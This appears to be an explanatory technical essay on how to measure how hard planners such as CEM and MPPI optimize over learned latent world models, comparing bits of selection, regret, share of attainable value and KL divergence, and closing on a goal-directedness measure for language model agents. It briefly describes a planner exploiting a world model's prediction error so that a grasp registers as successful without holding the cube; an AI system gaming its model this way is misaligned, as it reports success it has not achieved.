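# Measuring how hard a planner optimizes over a learned world model

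## The planner, the learned model and three ways to measure optimization

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. Engineers train it on recordings of a robot or simulated agent that include the camera images before and after each motor command. A second program, the planner, can then use the model to choose actions. Before the robot moves, the planner proposes a sequence of actions, uses the model to predict the outcome, compares that outcome with the goal, and tries other sequences until it finds one whose predicted outcome is close to the goal.

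Such a planner is an optimizer because it searches a space of possible plans for one that scores best. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how hard it optimizes. Bits of selection measure how rare a plan of that quality would be without any search. Regret is how much worse the plan is than the one a better-informed planner would have found. The share of attainable value is the fraction of the possible improvement that the planner has achieved. The three measures can give different results for the same plan, and errors in the learned model distort each one differently.

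The measurement matters because of a common argument about AI risk, which is that a system that searches hard enough for a high score under an imperfect objective will find outcomes its designers neither wanted nor foresaw. This argument applies to a deployed planner only as far as the planner optimizes strongly, and the size of its search does not settle that. It also matters what is being optimized, because strong optimization of the world pushes physical things into rare configurations, while strong optimization of the model's prediction may only find action sequences on which the model is wrong. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found such a case with a simulated robot arm, where the model predicted that a grasp that missed a cube would still attach the cube to the arm. A planner that exploits this error closes its gripper without holding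 the cube. That failure is perhaps harmful near people or fragile equipment, but it is different from the failure of an arm that is too good at achieving its goal.

### How a latent planner works

Much recent work follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A predictor then takes a latent state and an action and forecasts the next latent state, so the model never has to generate the future image. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes how LeCun's scheme uses such a model to plan. The model forecasts the results of possible plans, a separate module scores each forecast, and a planner carries out the first step of the best-scoring plan, then plans again from a new observation.

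Planning begins with two pictures, the current camera image and an image of the goal. The encoder turns the first into a latent state z₁ and the second into a latent state g. For a candidate plan a, which consists of actions u₁, u₂ and so on, the predictor then runs repeatedly on its own output:

ẑ₂ = pred(z₁, u₁), ẑ₃ = pred(ẑ₂, u₂), …

After the last action it arrives at a predicted end state, ẑ(a). The planner scores the plan by the squared distance between this end state and the goal:

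C(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − g‖²

This is the predicted cost, and lower is better. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) use essentially this cost. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sums absolute differences instead of squares. *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) allows a second term for robots that sense their own position, so that the arm has to match as well as the picture. All of these versions score only the end point, so two plans with the same predicted end state get the same cost, even if one scrapes along a wall on the way.

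Maes and colleagues use short plans of five steps, each made up of five consecutive motor commands, for a total of 25 commands. A longer plan takes more computation, and prediction errors accumulate because the predictor uses its own output as input.

When the search ends, the agent executes some or all of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again from there. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. Maes and colleagues let the agent run through all 25 commands before it replans, while the robots in *V-JEPA 2* replan after every action. Replanning complicates any measurement of optimization, because a poor plan does little harm if the agent can correct it a moment later. Measurements of a single plan reflect the search and the model, but the success rate of a whole episode also depends on these corrections.

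### The models and the tasks

Four models recur in this literature. DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, uses DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder that stays frozen. It represents each picture as a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers per patch, or about 75,000 numbers. Terver and colleagues use the name JEPA-WM both for the whole family of such models and for the checkpoints they released after comparing encoders, predictors and search procedures. LeWM (LeWorldModel) learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and has about 15 million parameters. It represents each picture as a single vector, which makes planning up to 48 times faster than with models built on large pretrained encoders. V-JEPA 2-AC adds a predictor of about 300 million parameters to a frozen video encoder. The predictor learned from less than 62 hours of robot video, and the model controls physical Franka arms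 in two laboratories that do not appear in that video.

The tasks are mostly simulated and look simple. The thresholds below come from *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), except the TwoRoom threshold, which comes from Sommer and Schilling. Distances are in each simulator's own units.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
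| PointMaze | Apply forces to a ball so that it travels through a U-shaped maze to a target | Ball within 0.5 of the target |
| Wall | Move from one room to another through the only door | Agent within 4.5 of the target |
| TwoRoom | The same kind of problem in a different implementation | Agent within 16 pixels of the target |
| PushT | Push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle | Pusher and block positions together within 20, block angle within 20 degrees |
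| Cube | Pick up a cube with a robot arm and put it down at a target | The benchmark's own placement test |
| Metaworld (reach-wall) | Move the gripper of a robot arm to a point beyond a wall | Gripper within 0.05 of the target |

### CEM, MPPI and gradient descent

No formula gives the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so the planner has to search for it in a large space. In Cube, a plan consists of 125 numbers (five steps, five commands per step and five components per command).

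The usual tool is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over plans and narrows it round by round:

1. Start with mean zero and variance one for every number in the plan. In units scaled to the recorded actions, this produces random commands of roughly ordinary size.
2. Draw 300 plans from the distribution and compute the predicted cost of each.
3. Keep the 30 cheapest, known as the elites.
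4. Replace the mean and variance of the distribution with those of the elites.
5. Go back to step 2, for 30 rounds in total, and return the final mean as the plan.

A standard configuration, which Maes and colleagues use on PushT, scores 300 candidate plans in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 per round, for a total of 9,000 scored plans. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* that, with five steps per plan, this requires 45,000 calls to the predictor. These calls take up more than 90% of the planning time on every model they profiled. Papers that report using "CEM" often depart from this configuration, so the amount of search can differ considerably between them. Maes and colleagues stop after 10 rounds on their other tasks, the V-JEPA 2-AC robots score 800 plans in each of 10 rounds, and the released JEPA-WM settings keep 10 plans per round instead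 of 30.

The 9,000 plans are not independent, because every round after the first draws from a distribution shaped by earlier selections. The search therefore concentrates quickly on one region and may never reach a better one elsewhere. Maes and colleagues warn that CEM is not guaranteed to find the global optimum and that it works less well as the number of action components grows. Zhang and Li stress that the agent executes the mean of the last elites, which the planner never scores. This mean can be a bad plan even when the elites are good. For example, if half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. Finding the predicted cost of the executed plan therefore requires running the model one more time.

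Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, has no hard cut between kept and discarded plans. The planner draws plans around its current one, computes their predicted costs, and moves to a weighted average of all of them. Plan i gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(−C(aᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−C(aⱼ)/λ)

and the procedure repeats from the new average. The temperature λ sets how greedy the average is. Sommer and Schilling use λ = 0.5 with 300 plans and 30 rounds, and at that setting a plan that costs one unit more than another gets about 14% of its weight. With λ near zero the cheapest plan takes everything; with a very large λ all plans count about equally and the search hardly moves.

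Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, work out how fast MPPI converges in a simplified case with linear dynamics, unlimited samples and a fixed sampling spread σ. Along a direction in which the cost has curvature k, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the optimum by

1 / (1 + σ²k/λ)

With σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, each round cuts the distance to a third of its previous value where the curvature is 1, so a few rounds are enough. Where the curvature is 0.01, each round removes only about 2%, and more than half of the original distance is left after 30 rounds. The same budget can therefore be more than enough for one part of a plan and far too small for another. The remaining distance is search error, which means the planner has missed a plan with a lower predicted cost.

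Gradient descent exploits the fact that the predictor is a neural network, so that the slope of the predicted cost with respect to every number in the plan is available. The planner begins with some plan, computes the slope by backpropagation through the model, and takes a small step downhill:

a ← a − η ∂C/∂a

Here η is the step size, and the planner repeats the update a fixed number of times. Adam, a popular variant, adapts the step size separately for each number in the plan. Since descent tends to settle in the nearest local minimum, Sommer and Schilling start from 300 plans in parallel, take 10 steps with each and execute the lowest-cost result (on TwoRoom they use 100 plans and 30 steps). Either way, that comes to 3,000 forward rollouts and 3,000 backward passes. This is hard to compare with CEM's 9,000 forward rollouts, since a backward pass takes a lot of compute but also gives the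 planner far more information than a single cost does. The number of plans scored is therefore a poor measure of optimization.

### The formulas for bits, regret and share

All three metrics take a plan and a cost, and each requires something to compare the plan with. The value of a plan is minus its cost.

Bits of selection require a base distribution, which stands for no optimization. For a plan a, and a second plan a′ drawn at random from the base distribution,

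B(a) = −log₂ Pr[C(a′) ≤ C(a)]

Ten bits mean that one random draw in 1,024 does at least as well, and each further bit halves that fraction. The Gaussian that CEM starts from is an obvious base distribution, but random motor noise and recorded behaviour are also candidates, and the choice is disputed. Bits depend only on how the cost ranks plans, so squaring or doubling a distance leaves them unchanged.

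Regret requires an oracle planner, a comparison planner that has something the real one lacks, such as the true dynamics, the true score or a known solution. If the oracle returns the plan a°,

R(a) = C(a) − C(a°)

Benchmarks sometimes supply a known solution. Maes and colleagues pick the start and the goal from the same recorded episode, 25 time steps apart in several of their tasks, so the recorded actions are a plan that works. Regret is measured in the units of the cost, which makes it hard to compare between papers. For example, Fu and Ning put a factor of one half in front of the squared distance, which halves every regret without changing the planner's decisions. Oracles also differ in strength between papers. Zhang and Li compare the top-scored plan with the best of a pool of 64, so a better plan outside the pool does not add to the regret.

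The share of attainable value requires two reference points, a baseline b and the best attainable plan m:

S(a) = (C(b) − C(a)) / (C(b) − C(m))

A share of 0 means no gain over the baseline, and a share of 1 means that nothing better was available. Sommer and Schilling apply the same idea to success rates on Cube, where an arm that does nothing already succeeds in 56% of the episodes with nearby goals. They rescale a success rate of s% to (s − 56)/(100 − 56), so a planner that succeeds in 74% of episodes gets 18 of the 44 available points, or 41%. The best attainable result depends on which actions the planner may use. For instance, the V-JEPA 2-AC planner may move the hand by no more than about 13 centimetres per action, because large movements were rare in the training data. Calculating the best attainable result without that limit would make the same planner look weaker.

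A made-up example shows how much the metrics can differ. Doing nothing has a cost of 10, and the best possible plan, which the oracle finds, has a cost of 2.

| | Cost of the plan | Random plans at least as good | Bits | Regret | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner A | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Planner B | 3 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 1 | 0.875 |

Planner B has twice the bits of planner A and half the regret, but its share is only 0.125 higher. Which measure best expresses "harder" depends on whether we care about rarity or benefit. If all the costs were squared, as they would be if the planners used squared distance instead of distance, the bits would stay at 10 and 20. The regrets would become 12 and 5, and the shares would rise to 0.875 and about 0.95, even though both planners would return the same plans as before.

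Regret and share are closer relatives than their definitions suggest. Zhang and Li divide the regret of the top-scored plan by the regret that a random pick from the same pool would incur, with both summed over all episodes:

NR = Σ (J_top − J_best) / Σ (J_mean − J_best)

J is the cost of a plan once the agent has executed it, and the subscripts top, best and mean refer to the top-scored plan, the best plan and the average plan in the pool. This normalised regret is 1 for a random pick and 0 for a perfect one. Subtracting it from 1 gives Σ (J_mean − J_top) / Σ (J_mean − J_best), the share of attainable value on a scale from a random pick at 0 to the best plan in the pool at 1. Normalised regret can't be converted to bits in this way, because calculating bits also requires knowing how common good plans are.

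### Predicted cost, real cost and task error

Each of these formulas contains a cost, which for a planner over a learned model can be any of three quantities. The predicted cost, ‖ẑ(a) − g‖², is what the planner minimizes. The real cost has the same form, ‖z(a) − g‖², but z(a) is the encoding of the image that the camera takes after the agent has executed the plan. Task error is measured without the model, as either the physical distance from the goal or failure of the task's own success test. Zhang and Li compute all three for the same plans and call them predicted score, observed score and true cost. Their true cost is the distance divided by the success threshold, so a plan succeeds exactly when it is below 1.

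A plan's predicted and real costs use the same encoder, goal and distance, so they differ only through the predictor's errors. Real cost and task error diverge because of the geometry of the latent space. Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, observe that success in moving an object depends on its position and orientation, which a distance between latent states may not reflect.

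Sommer and Schilling prove that even perfect prediction is no protection. Take a model that forecasts every latent state exactly. Multiply all latent states by an invertible matrix A, and replace the predictor with one that undoes the multiplication, predicts as before and multiplies again:

pred_A(z, u) = A · pred(A⁻¹z, u)

The new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, but its distances can differ because the matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. If two goals lie in different directions from the current state, then for any chosen factor, one matrix makes the first goal nearer than the second by that factor, and another matrix does the reverse. Two models with no prediction error can therefore rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. The theorem shows that low prediction error is no evidence that a model's latent distances are good, though it does not show that the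 distances in real models are bad.

Either gap can produce scoring error, in which the predicted cost ranks a worse plan above a better one. *V-JEPA 2* gives a small example from a physical arm. It maps the predicted cost of one reaching movement over a range of actions, and the minimum falls at about half of the displacement that leads to the goal. A perfect search over that cost would stop short, and the planner would have to replan to cover the rest.

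A planner can optimize hard on predicted cost and weakly on task error. For example, CEM might return a plan for PushT whose predicted cost only one random plan in a million would match, which is 20 bits of optimization. When the agent executes that plan, the block might end up only as close to its target as one random plan in eight would have left it, which is 3 bits. Both figures are correct. The search was strong, but it mostly selected for a plan that the model rates too well. Regret in predicted cost has the same limitation, since a plan with zero regret is the best one according to the model but may still do badly on the task.

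Task error can also be misleading. In TwoRoom, it is the straight-line distance to the target in pixels, so it is small for an agent just across the wall from its target, even though the agent would need a long detour to get there.

Predicted cost takes only computing time to measure, but real cost and task error require executing plans. Measuring bits of selection with either of these two means executing a large sample of random plans from the same starting state as the planner's own. As Zhang and Li note, executing every candidate from one state requires an environment that the experimenter can reset exactly. This is possible in a simulator, but a robot arm at a table with a cup in front of it can be reset only roughly, if at all.

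## Bits of selection and the choice of a base distribution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed the formula for bits of selection in a blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), to express how small a target an optimizer hits. He ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and applies the formula with a base measure that gives each outcome the probability it would have if nothing were optimizing.

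Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, works through a small case with three flips of a fair coin, where more heads are better:

| Heads | Probability of at least as many | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3 |

If the coin lands heads nine times out of ten, three heads come up 73% of the time, and the same result scores less than half a bit.

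Altair expects the difference in bits between two states to be more useful than the score of a single state, partly because only the worst outcome scores zero. A random draw from a continuous base distribution scores 1.44 bits on average, so the first bit or so of a planner's score is not evidence of search.

Yudkowsky wrote mainly about outcomes, but he added that a plan can be rated in the same way, by how improbably good its expected result is relative to a measure over all possible plans. The two ratings agree in a deterministic environment. Random plans lead to random outcomes, and the cost depends only on the outcome, so a plan and its outcome have the same percentile.

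### Effort, the size of the space and the size of the gain

Bits describe the result of a search but not how much work it took. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post objected that the formula omits the number of trials. Another compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the two peaks are equally rare, both optimizers get the same bits, although the second had the harder problem. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort, which depends on the searcher. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one participant argued that the measure already accounts for computation implicitly, presumably because a system that wastes time achieves less. That argument is reasonable for a robot that has to act within a second, but it doesn't apply to a benchmark that lets the planner run as long as it needs.

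Bits also grow with the number of possible outcomes. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, where lower is better, and it prints 0. If the number can have up to ten digits, this is one outcome in ten billion, or 33 bits. If it can have up to twenty digits, the same program scores 66 bits, though its task is no harder.

Bits also don't measure the size of the gain, because they depend only on how plans rank. In PushT, a random plan may well miss the block. If only one random plan in a million touches it, a plan that moves the block slightly towards the target already has about 20 bits. Pushing the block the rest of the way might add only five more, even though that push provides nearly all of the benefit.

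Averaging bits over episodes makes this worse, because a planner that alternates between perfect and useless episodes can score higher than a reliable one while achieving less utility. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, which are equally likely under the base distribution. One action always produces the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3 and a score of 0.58 bits. Another produces the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2 and an average score of 0.79 bits.

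The obvious repair is to weight each outcome by its utility, and ask what fraction of the utility expected by default, counted from the worst outcome upwards, comes from outcomes at least this good. *Optimisation Measures* rejects this because the score then depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can never happen. In the example, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits. Add an impossible outcome worth minus a million and it scores 1.58, which is just what Yudkowsky's formula gives. (The post describes the distortion as going the other way, towards zero, but the formula doesn't bear that out.)

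A commenter on the LessWrong forum proposed treating the planner as if it had drawn N random plans and returned the best, then estimating N from the quality of the returned plan. If a fraction u of random plans does at least as well as that plan, the likelihood of N is N(1 − u)^(N−1), which peaks close to N = 1/u. For a single plan, this estimate is equivalent to the number of bits, with 10 bits corresponding to about 1,000 draws. The estimate is rough, because any N from about 60 to 4,500 fits a 10-bit plan tolerably well.

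Over k episodes the estimate becomes

N = −k / Σ ln(1 − uᵢ)

and here the two units part company. Suppose half of all random plans match the planner in one episode and one in a million matches it in another. The average is about 10.5 bits, but the best estimate of N is 3, because a planner that really drew a thousand plans would almost never return a mediocre one. For judging whether a planner is reliably strong, the equivalent number of tries looks like the better summary.

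### An impossibility result

*Optimisation Measures* also sets out what a measure based on utility should do, and proves how little room this leaves. The setting has a default distribution over outcomes, an achieved distribution for each action, and a utility function. The formal requirements are these:

- The measure changes continuously with all three inputs.
- Multiplying utility by a positive constant makes no difference.
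- Adding a constant to utility makes no difference.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- The score of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes, a property called convex-linearity.

A final, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting, meaning that it should do more than restate expected utility.

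The formal requirements are compatible with one another, but together they rule out the informal one. By convex-linearity, the measure is an average of scores for single outcomes. Since higher expected utility always means a higher score, these scores must rank every gamble exactly as utility does. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two functions which rank all gambles alike differ only in scale and zero point. The measure is therefore expected utility in other units, with zero at the default level:

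(expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) / scale

One loophole, acknowledged in the post, is that the scale may depend on the default distribution and the utility function in some subtle and interesting way.

Yudkowsky's measure is convex-linear and does not depend on the utility function's scale or zero point, but it fails the other three formal requirements. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up convex-linearity instead. His measure is the size of the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility as the actual one, so a large disturbance that achieves little scores low.

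One natural choice of scale is the utility of the best outcome minus the default expected utility. The formula then gives the share of attainable value, with the average random plan as the baseline. A LessWrong commenter proposed replacing bits with this measure for strong optimizers that get near the maximum, and with the number of standard deviations of improvement over the base distribution for weak ones. Both measures are linear in utility, so neither measures rarity, but that hardly matters for deciding whether a planner is useful.

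### KL divergence over plans and over outcomes

A second quantity often goes by the same unit, and it is easy to mistake for bits of selection. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the planner's distribution Q over plans has moved from the base distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) log₂ [Q(a)/P(a)]

If a planner draws random plans until one falls in the best 1/1,024 and returns it, Q is the base distribution restricted to that fraction, and its KL divergence from the base distribution is exactly 10 bits. The two quantities agree in this case, but in others KL divergence also counts changes to the distribution that don't affect the cost.

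Suppose there are four equally likely plans. Two of them lead the agent to the left and two to the right. A planner that always picks the first left-hand plan has a divergence of 2 bits over plans, but only 1 bit over outcomes, since the agent would have gone left half the time anyway. The other bit went into choosing between two plans with the same result. In general,

KL over plans = KL over outcomes + average KL among plans with the same outcome

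and because the last term can't be negative, the divergence over plans is at least the divergence over outcomes. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

The same issue arises with language models that generate n answers and return the best-scored one. Papers commonly give the divergence of this procedure as ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For 9,000 draws, the formula gives 11.7 bits. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true value can be far lower, with an example in which it never exceeds one bit while the formula grows without limit. In that example, only two answers are possible and they are equally likely, so further draws barely change the result once the better answer is almost certain. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses data-processing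 inequalities to derive the formula as an upper bound. The formula can also overstate the divergence for a planner whose outcomes fall into a few classes, such as getting through the door or not.

### Three counts for the cross-entropy method

CEM keeps a Gaussian over plans, so its divergence from the first round has a simple formula. If the first round has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number in the plan, and the search has since arrived at means μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ, then in bits

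KL = Σᵢ [ −log₂ σᵢ + (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1)/(2 ln 2) ]

Suppose a plan has 50 numbers (five steps, five commands per step, two components per command). If the standard deviation of each number shrinks from 1 to 0.1 while its mean stays at 0, each number contributes 3.32 − 0.71 = 2.61 bits by the author's arithmetic, for a total of about 130 bits. Moving every mean by one original standard deviation as well would add another 36 bits.

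There are two other ways to count the bits of selection in the standard search, which runs 30 rounds of 300 plans each. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the 9,000 plans scored gives about 13 bits. Adding up the rounds gives about 100 bits, since each round keeps one plan in ten, which is 3.3 bits.

The 13 bits are roughly what the best of 9,000 independent random plans would score. CEM can do better because each round searches where earlier rounds did well. For example, in a guessing game where each guess is answered "higher" or "lower", 20 guesses are enough to find any number up to a million, which is 20 bits, whereas the best of 20 random guesses scores four or five bits.

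The figure of 100 bits can be too high because CEM draws each round's plans from a Gaussian fitted to the previous round's elites. It would be right if each round instead drew from the base distribution, restricted to plans that pass the previous round's cut-off, since each cut would then leave a tenth of what remained. Once the Gaussian has collapsed, its 300 plans are nearly identical, and keeping the best 30 adds 3.3 bits to the count while the cost hardly changes. The count can also be too low, because the planner executes the mean of the elites, which can be much better than any single elite when their deviations cancel.

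The 130 bits measure how far the sampling distribution has narrowed, whether or not this affects the cost. If the cost is the sum of the squares of all 50 numbers, the narrowing lowers it. A typical plan from the final Gaussian has a cost of about 0.5, and only about 1 in 2¹³⁴ random plans has a cost that low. If the cost depends on only one of the 50 numbers, a plan in which that number is 0.1 from its best value has 3.7 bits of selection, because 8% of random plans come as close.

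CEM narrows its distribution even over numbers in a plan that don't affect its cost. Thirty elites are a small sample, so their mean and variance differ by chance from those of the distribution that produced them, and the difference carries over into the next round. If the costs are pure noise, the elites are a random tenth of the plans. Under the plain update rule, the author's arithmetic then gives an expected divergence of 1.5 bits per number after 30 rounds, or about 74 bits for the whole plan, even though the selection was random. Reporting a CEM planner's KL divergence over plans as its optimization strength seems unwise without running this control.

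The divergence also does not describe the executed plan, which is a single point. A planner that always returns the same plan has infinite divergence from any Gaussian, even if that plan is bad.

### Temperature in MPPI

In MPPI the base distribution is part of the derivation. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, describe it as roughly analogous to a Bayesian prior and usually take it to be random noise around zero control. They look for the distribution q over plans that minimizes

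expected cost + λ · KL(q‖p)

where p is the base distribution and the divergence is in nats. The solution reweights the base distribution by cost:

q(a) = p(a) · exp(−C(a)/λ) / η

The constant η makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting q into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖p) = −E_q[C]/λ − ln η

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the temperature λ has units of cost. At λ = 0.5, one more nat of divergence is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected cost by at least 0.5.

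A simple case shows how strongly the temperature controls the result. Let the cost be half the sum of the squares of 50 numbers, with a standard Gaussian as the base. Each variance then shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + 1/λ), the same factor by which Fu and Ning's planner approaches the optimum in each round. The figures are again the author's arithmetic:

| Temperature λ | Remaining variance | KL per number (bits) | KL for 50 numbers (bits) |
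|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 1.5 | 75 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 3.1 | 155 |

A real planner can't follow this curve to its end because it samples only a few hundred plans per round. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback*, track the entropy of the sample weights, divided by its maximum. This normalized entropy Ĥ is 1 when all M plans have equal weight and approaches 0 as one plan takes all the weight. The divergence of the weights from equal weights is (1 − Ĥ) · log₂ M bits. With 300 plans, this divergence cannot exceed 8.2 bits per round, however low the temperature.

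If the temperature falls too fast, the weights collapse onto a few plans and the average becomes mostly sampling noise. If it stays high, the average remains biased away from the best plan. Wang and colleagues therefore lower the temperature quickly while the entropy is high and slowly once it is low. On simulated motion-planning tasks, their method converged up to 73% faster than existing ones. In their setup, each round samples around the current plan, so the base distribution changes from round to round, and the bits from successive rounds do not sum to the divergence from the first base distribution.

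The ideal MPPI distribution is also a useful benchmark for other planners because, among all distributions with the same expected cost, it has the smallest divergence KL(q‖p) from the base. Garrabrant's least disturbance is similar but takes the divergence in the opposite order, KL(p‖q). If CEM reaches some expected cost with 130 bits and the ideal distribution reaches it with 40, the other 90 bits did not lower the expected cost, and random drift may account for some of them.

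### Estimating a percentile that is too rare to sample

A few thousand random plans are enough to measure a 5-bit plan. For a 20-bit plan, only about one random plan in a million is as good, and estimating that probability to within about 10% takes some 100 million random plans. If none of 10,000 random plans is as good as the plan being measured, we can say with 95% confidence only that the plan has at least 11.7 bits.

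Multilevel splitting gets around this by breaking a rare event into a chain of common ones. With a Gaussian base distribution it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution and find the cost that the best 100 stay below. This cost is the first threshold.
2. Copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 plans again.
3. Shake each copy several times. A shake replaces the plan a with √(1 − β²) · a + β · ξ, where ξ is a fresh draw from the (zero-mean) base distribution and β is between 0 and 1. Keep the new plan only if its cost is still below the threshold.
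4. Set the next threshold at the best tenth of the shaken plans, and repeat until the next threshold would fall below the cost of the planner's plan.

The estimated probability is the product of a factor of 1/10 for each completed level and the fraction of plans in the last set that do at least as well as the planner's. A 20-bit plan takes six levels, which with ten shakes per copy means scoring roughly 60,000 plans instead of 100 million. If the copies were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%, or 0.3 bits. They aren't quite independent, so the real error is larger, but even a factor-of-two error is only one bit.

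The procedure is much like CEM, except that the shake preserves the base distribution below the threshold, whereas CEM replaces it with a new Gaussian. One can therefore multiply the tenths here but not in CEM.

A temperature can replace the thresholds. *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) describes the principle behind simulated annealing, which is to sample solutions with a probability that falls exponentially with their cost and gradually lower the temperature until only the best remain. According to the paper, sampling from such a distribution is often hard in itself. Another option is importance sampling, which draws plans from a distribution that favours good ones, such as CEM's final Gaussian, and weights each plan by how much more or less likely it was under the base distribution than under the one it was drawn from.

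All of these methods can miss a whole region. If the best plans go around a wall to the right and every survivor of the first level goes left, splitting will probably never find the right-hand route. It will then underestimate how common good plans are and overestimate the planner's bits. Running it several times from fresh random plans is a partial check. If the bits are measured on predicted cost, some of them will reflect plans whose cost the model underestimates. If they are measured on real cost or task error, all 60,000 scored plans must be executed, which is practical only with a fast simulator.

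### Which base distribution?

*MPPI-Generic* (2024), which describes a software library for MPPI, notes that the base distribution can be any distribution, though some would be intractable. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice, and that an outcome becomes less surprising the more one assumes about the system. At least four candidates make sense for a planner over a world model.

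A **uniform distribution over actions** makes every plan within the action limits equally likely. This base doesn't depend on any planner, which helps when comparing several, but it does depend on the limits. If a plan consists of 50 numbers and the good plans lie well inside the limits, doubling the range of each number adds 50 bits to every plan's score. The V-JEPA 2-AC planner would gain bits this way if its engineers relaxed the cap on hand movements, even if it returned exactly the same plans.

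The base distribution can be the Gaussian that CEM or MPPI samples from in its first round. This requires no extra sampling and isolates what the search adds. But the planner can start from a heuristic plan, as Wang and colleagues mention, or from the remainder of its previous plan if it replans. A better starting plan leaves fewer bits for the search to add, so improving the planner can lower its measured optimization.

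This Gaussian also draws each command independently, so the commands largely cancel out. Suppose an agent must move in one direction for 25 commands, at an average of one standard deviation per command. Independent draws achieve this about once in 3.5 million tries, so walking in a straight line scores 21.7 bits. If the base distribution instead drew one command and held it for all 25, about one plan in six would get as far, and the same walk would score 2.7 bits.

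People and trained agents tend to move steadily, so using recorded action sequences as the base distribution largely removes the credit a planner gets for walking straight. The score then depends on who made the recordings, so a competent planner has almost no bits against expert demonstrations but may have many against random exploration. The number of recordings limits how many bits can be measured, since counting among 1,000 of them can't establish much more than 10 bits. The recordings also begin in many different states, so the experimenter has to replay them from the planner's starting state, where some of them make no sense.

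The base can be a **learned policy**, a network that proposes an action directly, without search. Bits then measure what planning adds to the policy's own proposals. Yudkowsky observed something similar in people, who give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, because they would probably have thought of it themselves. This base is realistic for an engineer deciding whether a search is worth the computing time. It is a poor choice for comparing systems, because every improvement to the policy lowers the planner's score.

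Recorded behaviour seems the best of the four base distributions for measuring how far a planner changes what usually happens in the world, provided the recordings show what would happen without the planner. The Gaussian used at a cold start is more practical for comparing two search procedures on one model, as long as both planners use the same Gaussian. A gradient planner that starts from a single plan has no such distribution, so it needs one from another source.

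## The share of attainable value: a measure built for language model agents

A planner can miss the best plan because its world model is poor or because its search is incomplete. Researchers who study language model agents have a similar problem, since an agent that fails at a task may lack the necessary skills, or it may have them and not use them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's result with the result it would get if it used its skills fully. They call the ratio goal-directedness:

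GD = (E[R] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_full] − E[R_random])

Here R is the agent's total reward on the task, R_random is the reward of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and R_full is the reward of the best policy with the agent's level of capability. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than random and 1 if it does as well as its capabilities allow. Because the share of attainable value is limited by the agent's own capabilities, a weak agent can score 1 on a task that it solves badly.

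### Estimating what an agent could do

Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in Blocksworld, a simulated table with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The agent can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. There are four tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the agent builds the highest tower it can from two blocks.
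- In Cognitive Effort, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the two towers, while the simulator sometimes swaps an action for a random one or inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- The Combined Task is the same, except that the agent has to find out the heights by measuring.

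Nobody can observe R_full directly, so the researchers test each skill alone and simulate an agent that applies it fully. Information Gathering needs only one skill, estimating heights, and the simulation runs as follows:

1. Ask the agent to estimate the height of a single block, repeat this many times, and record the errors.
2. Take the true block heights from a run of the full task and add a randomly drawn error to each.
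3. Pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
4. Record the true height of the tower they make.

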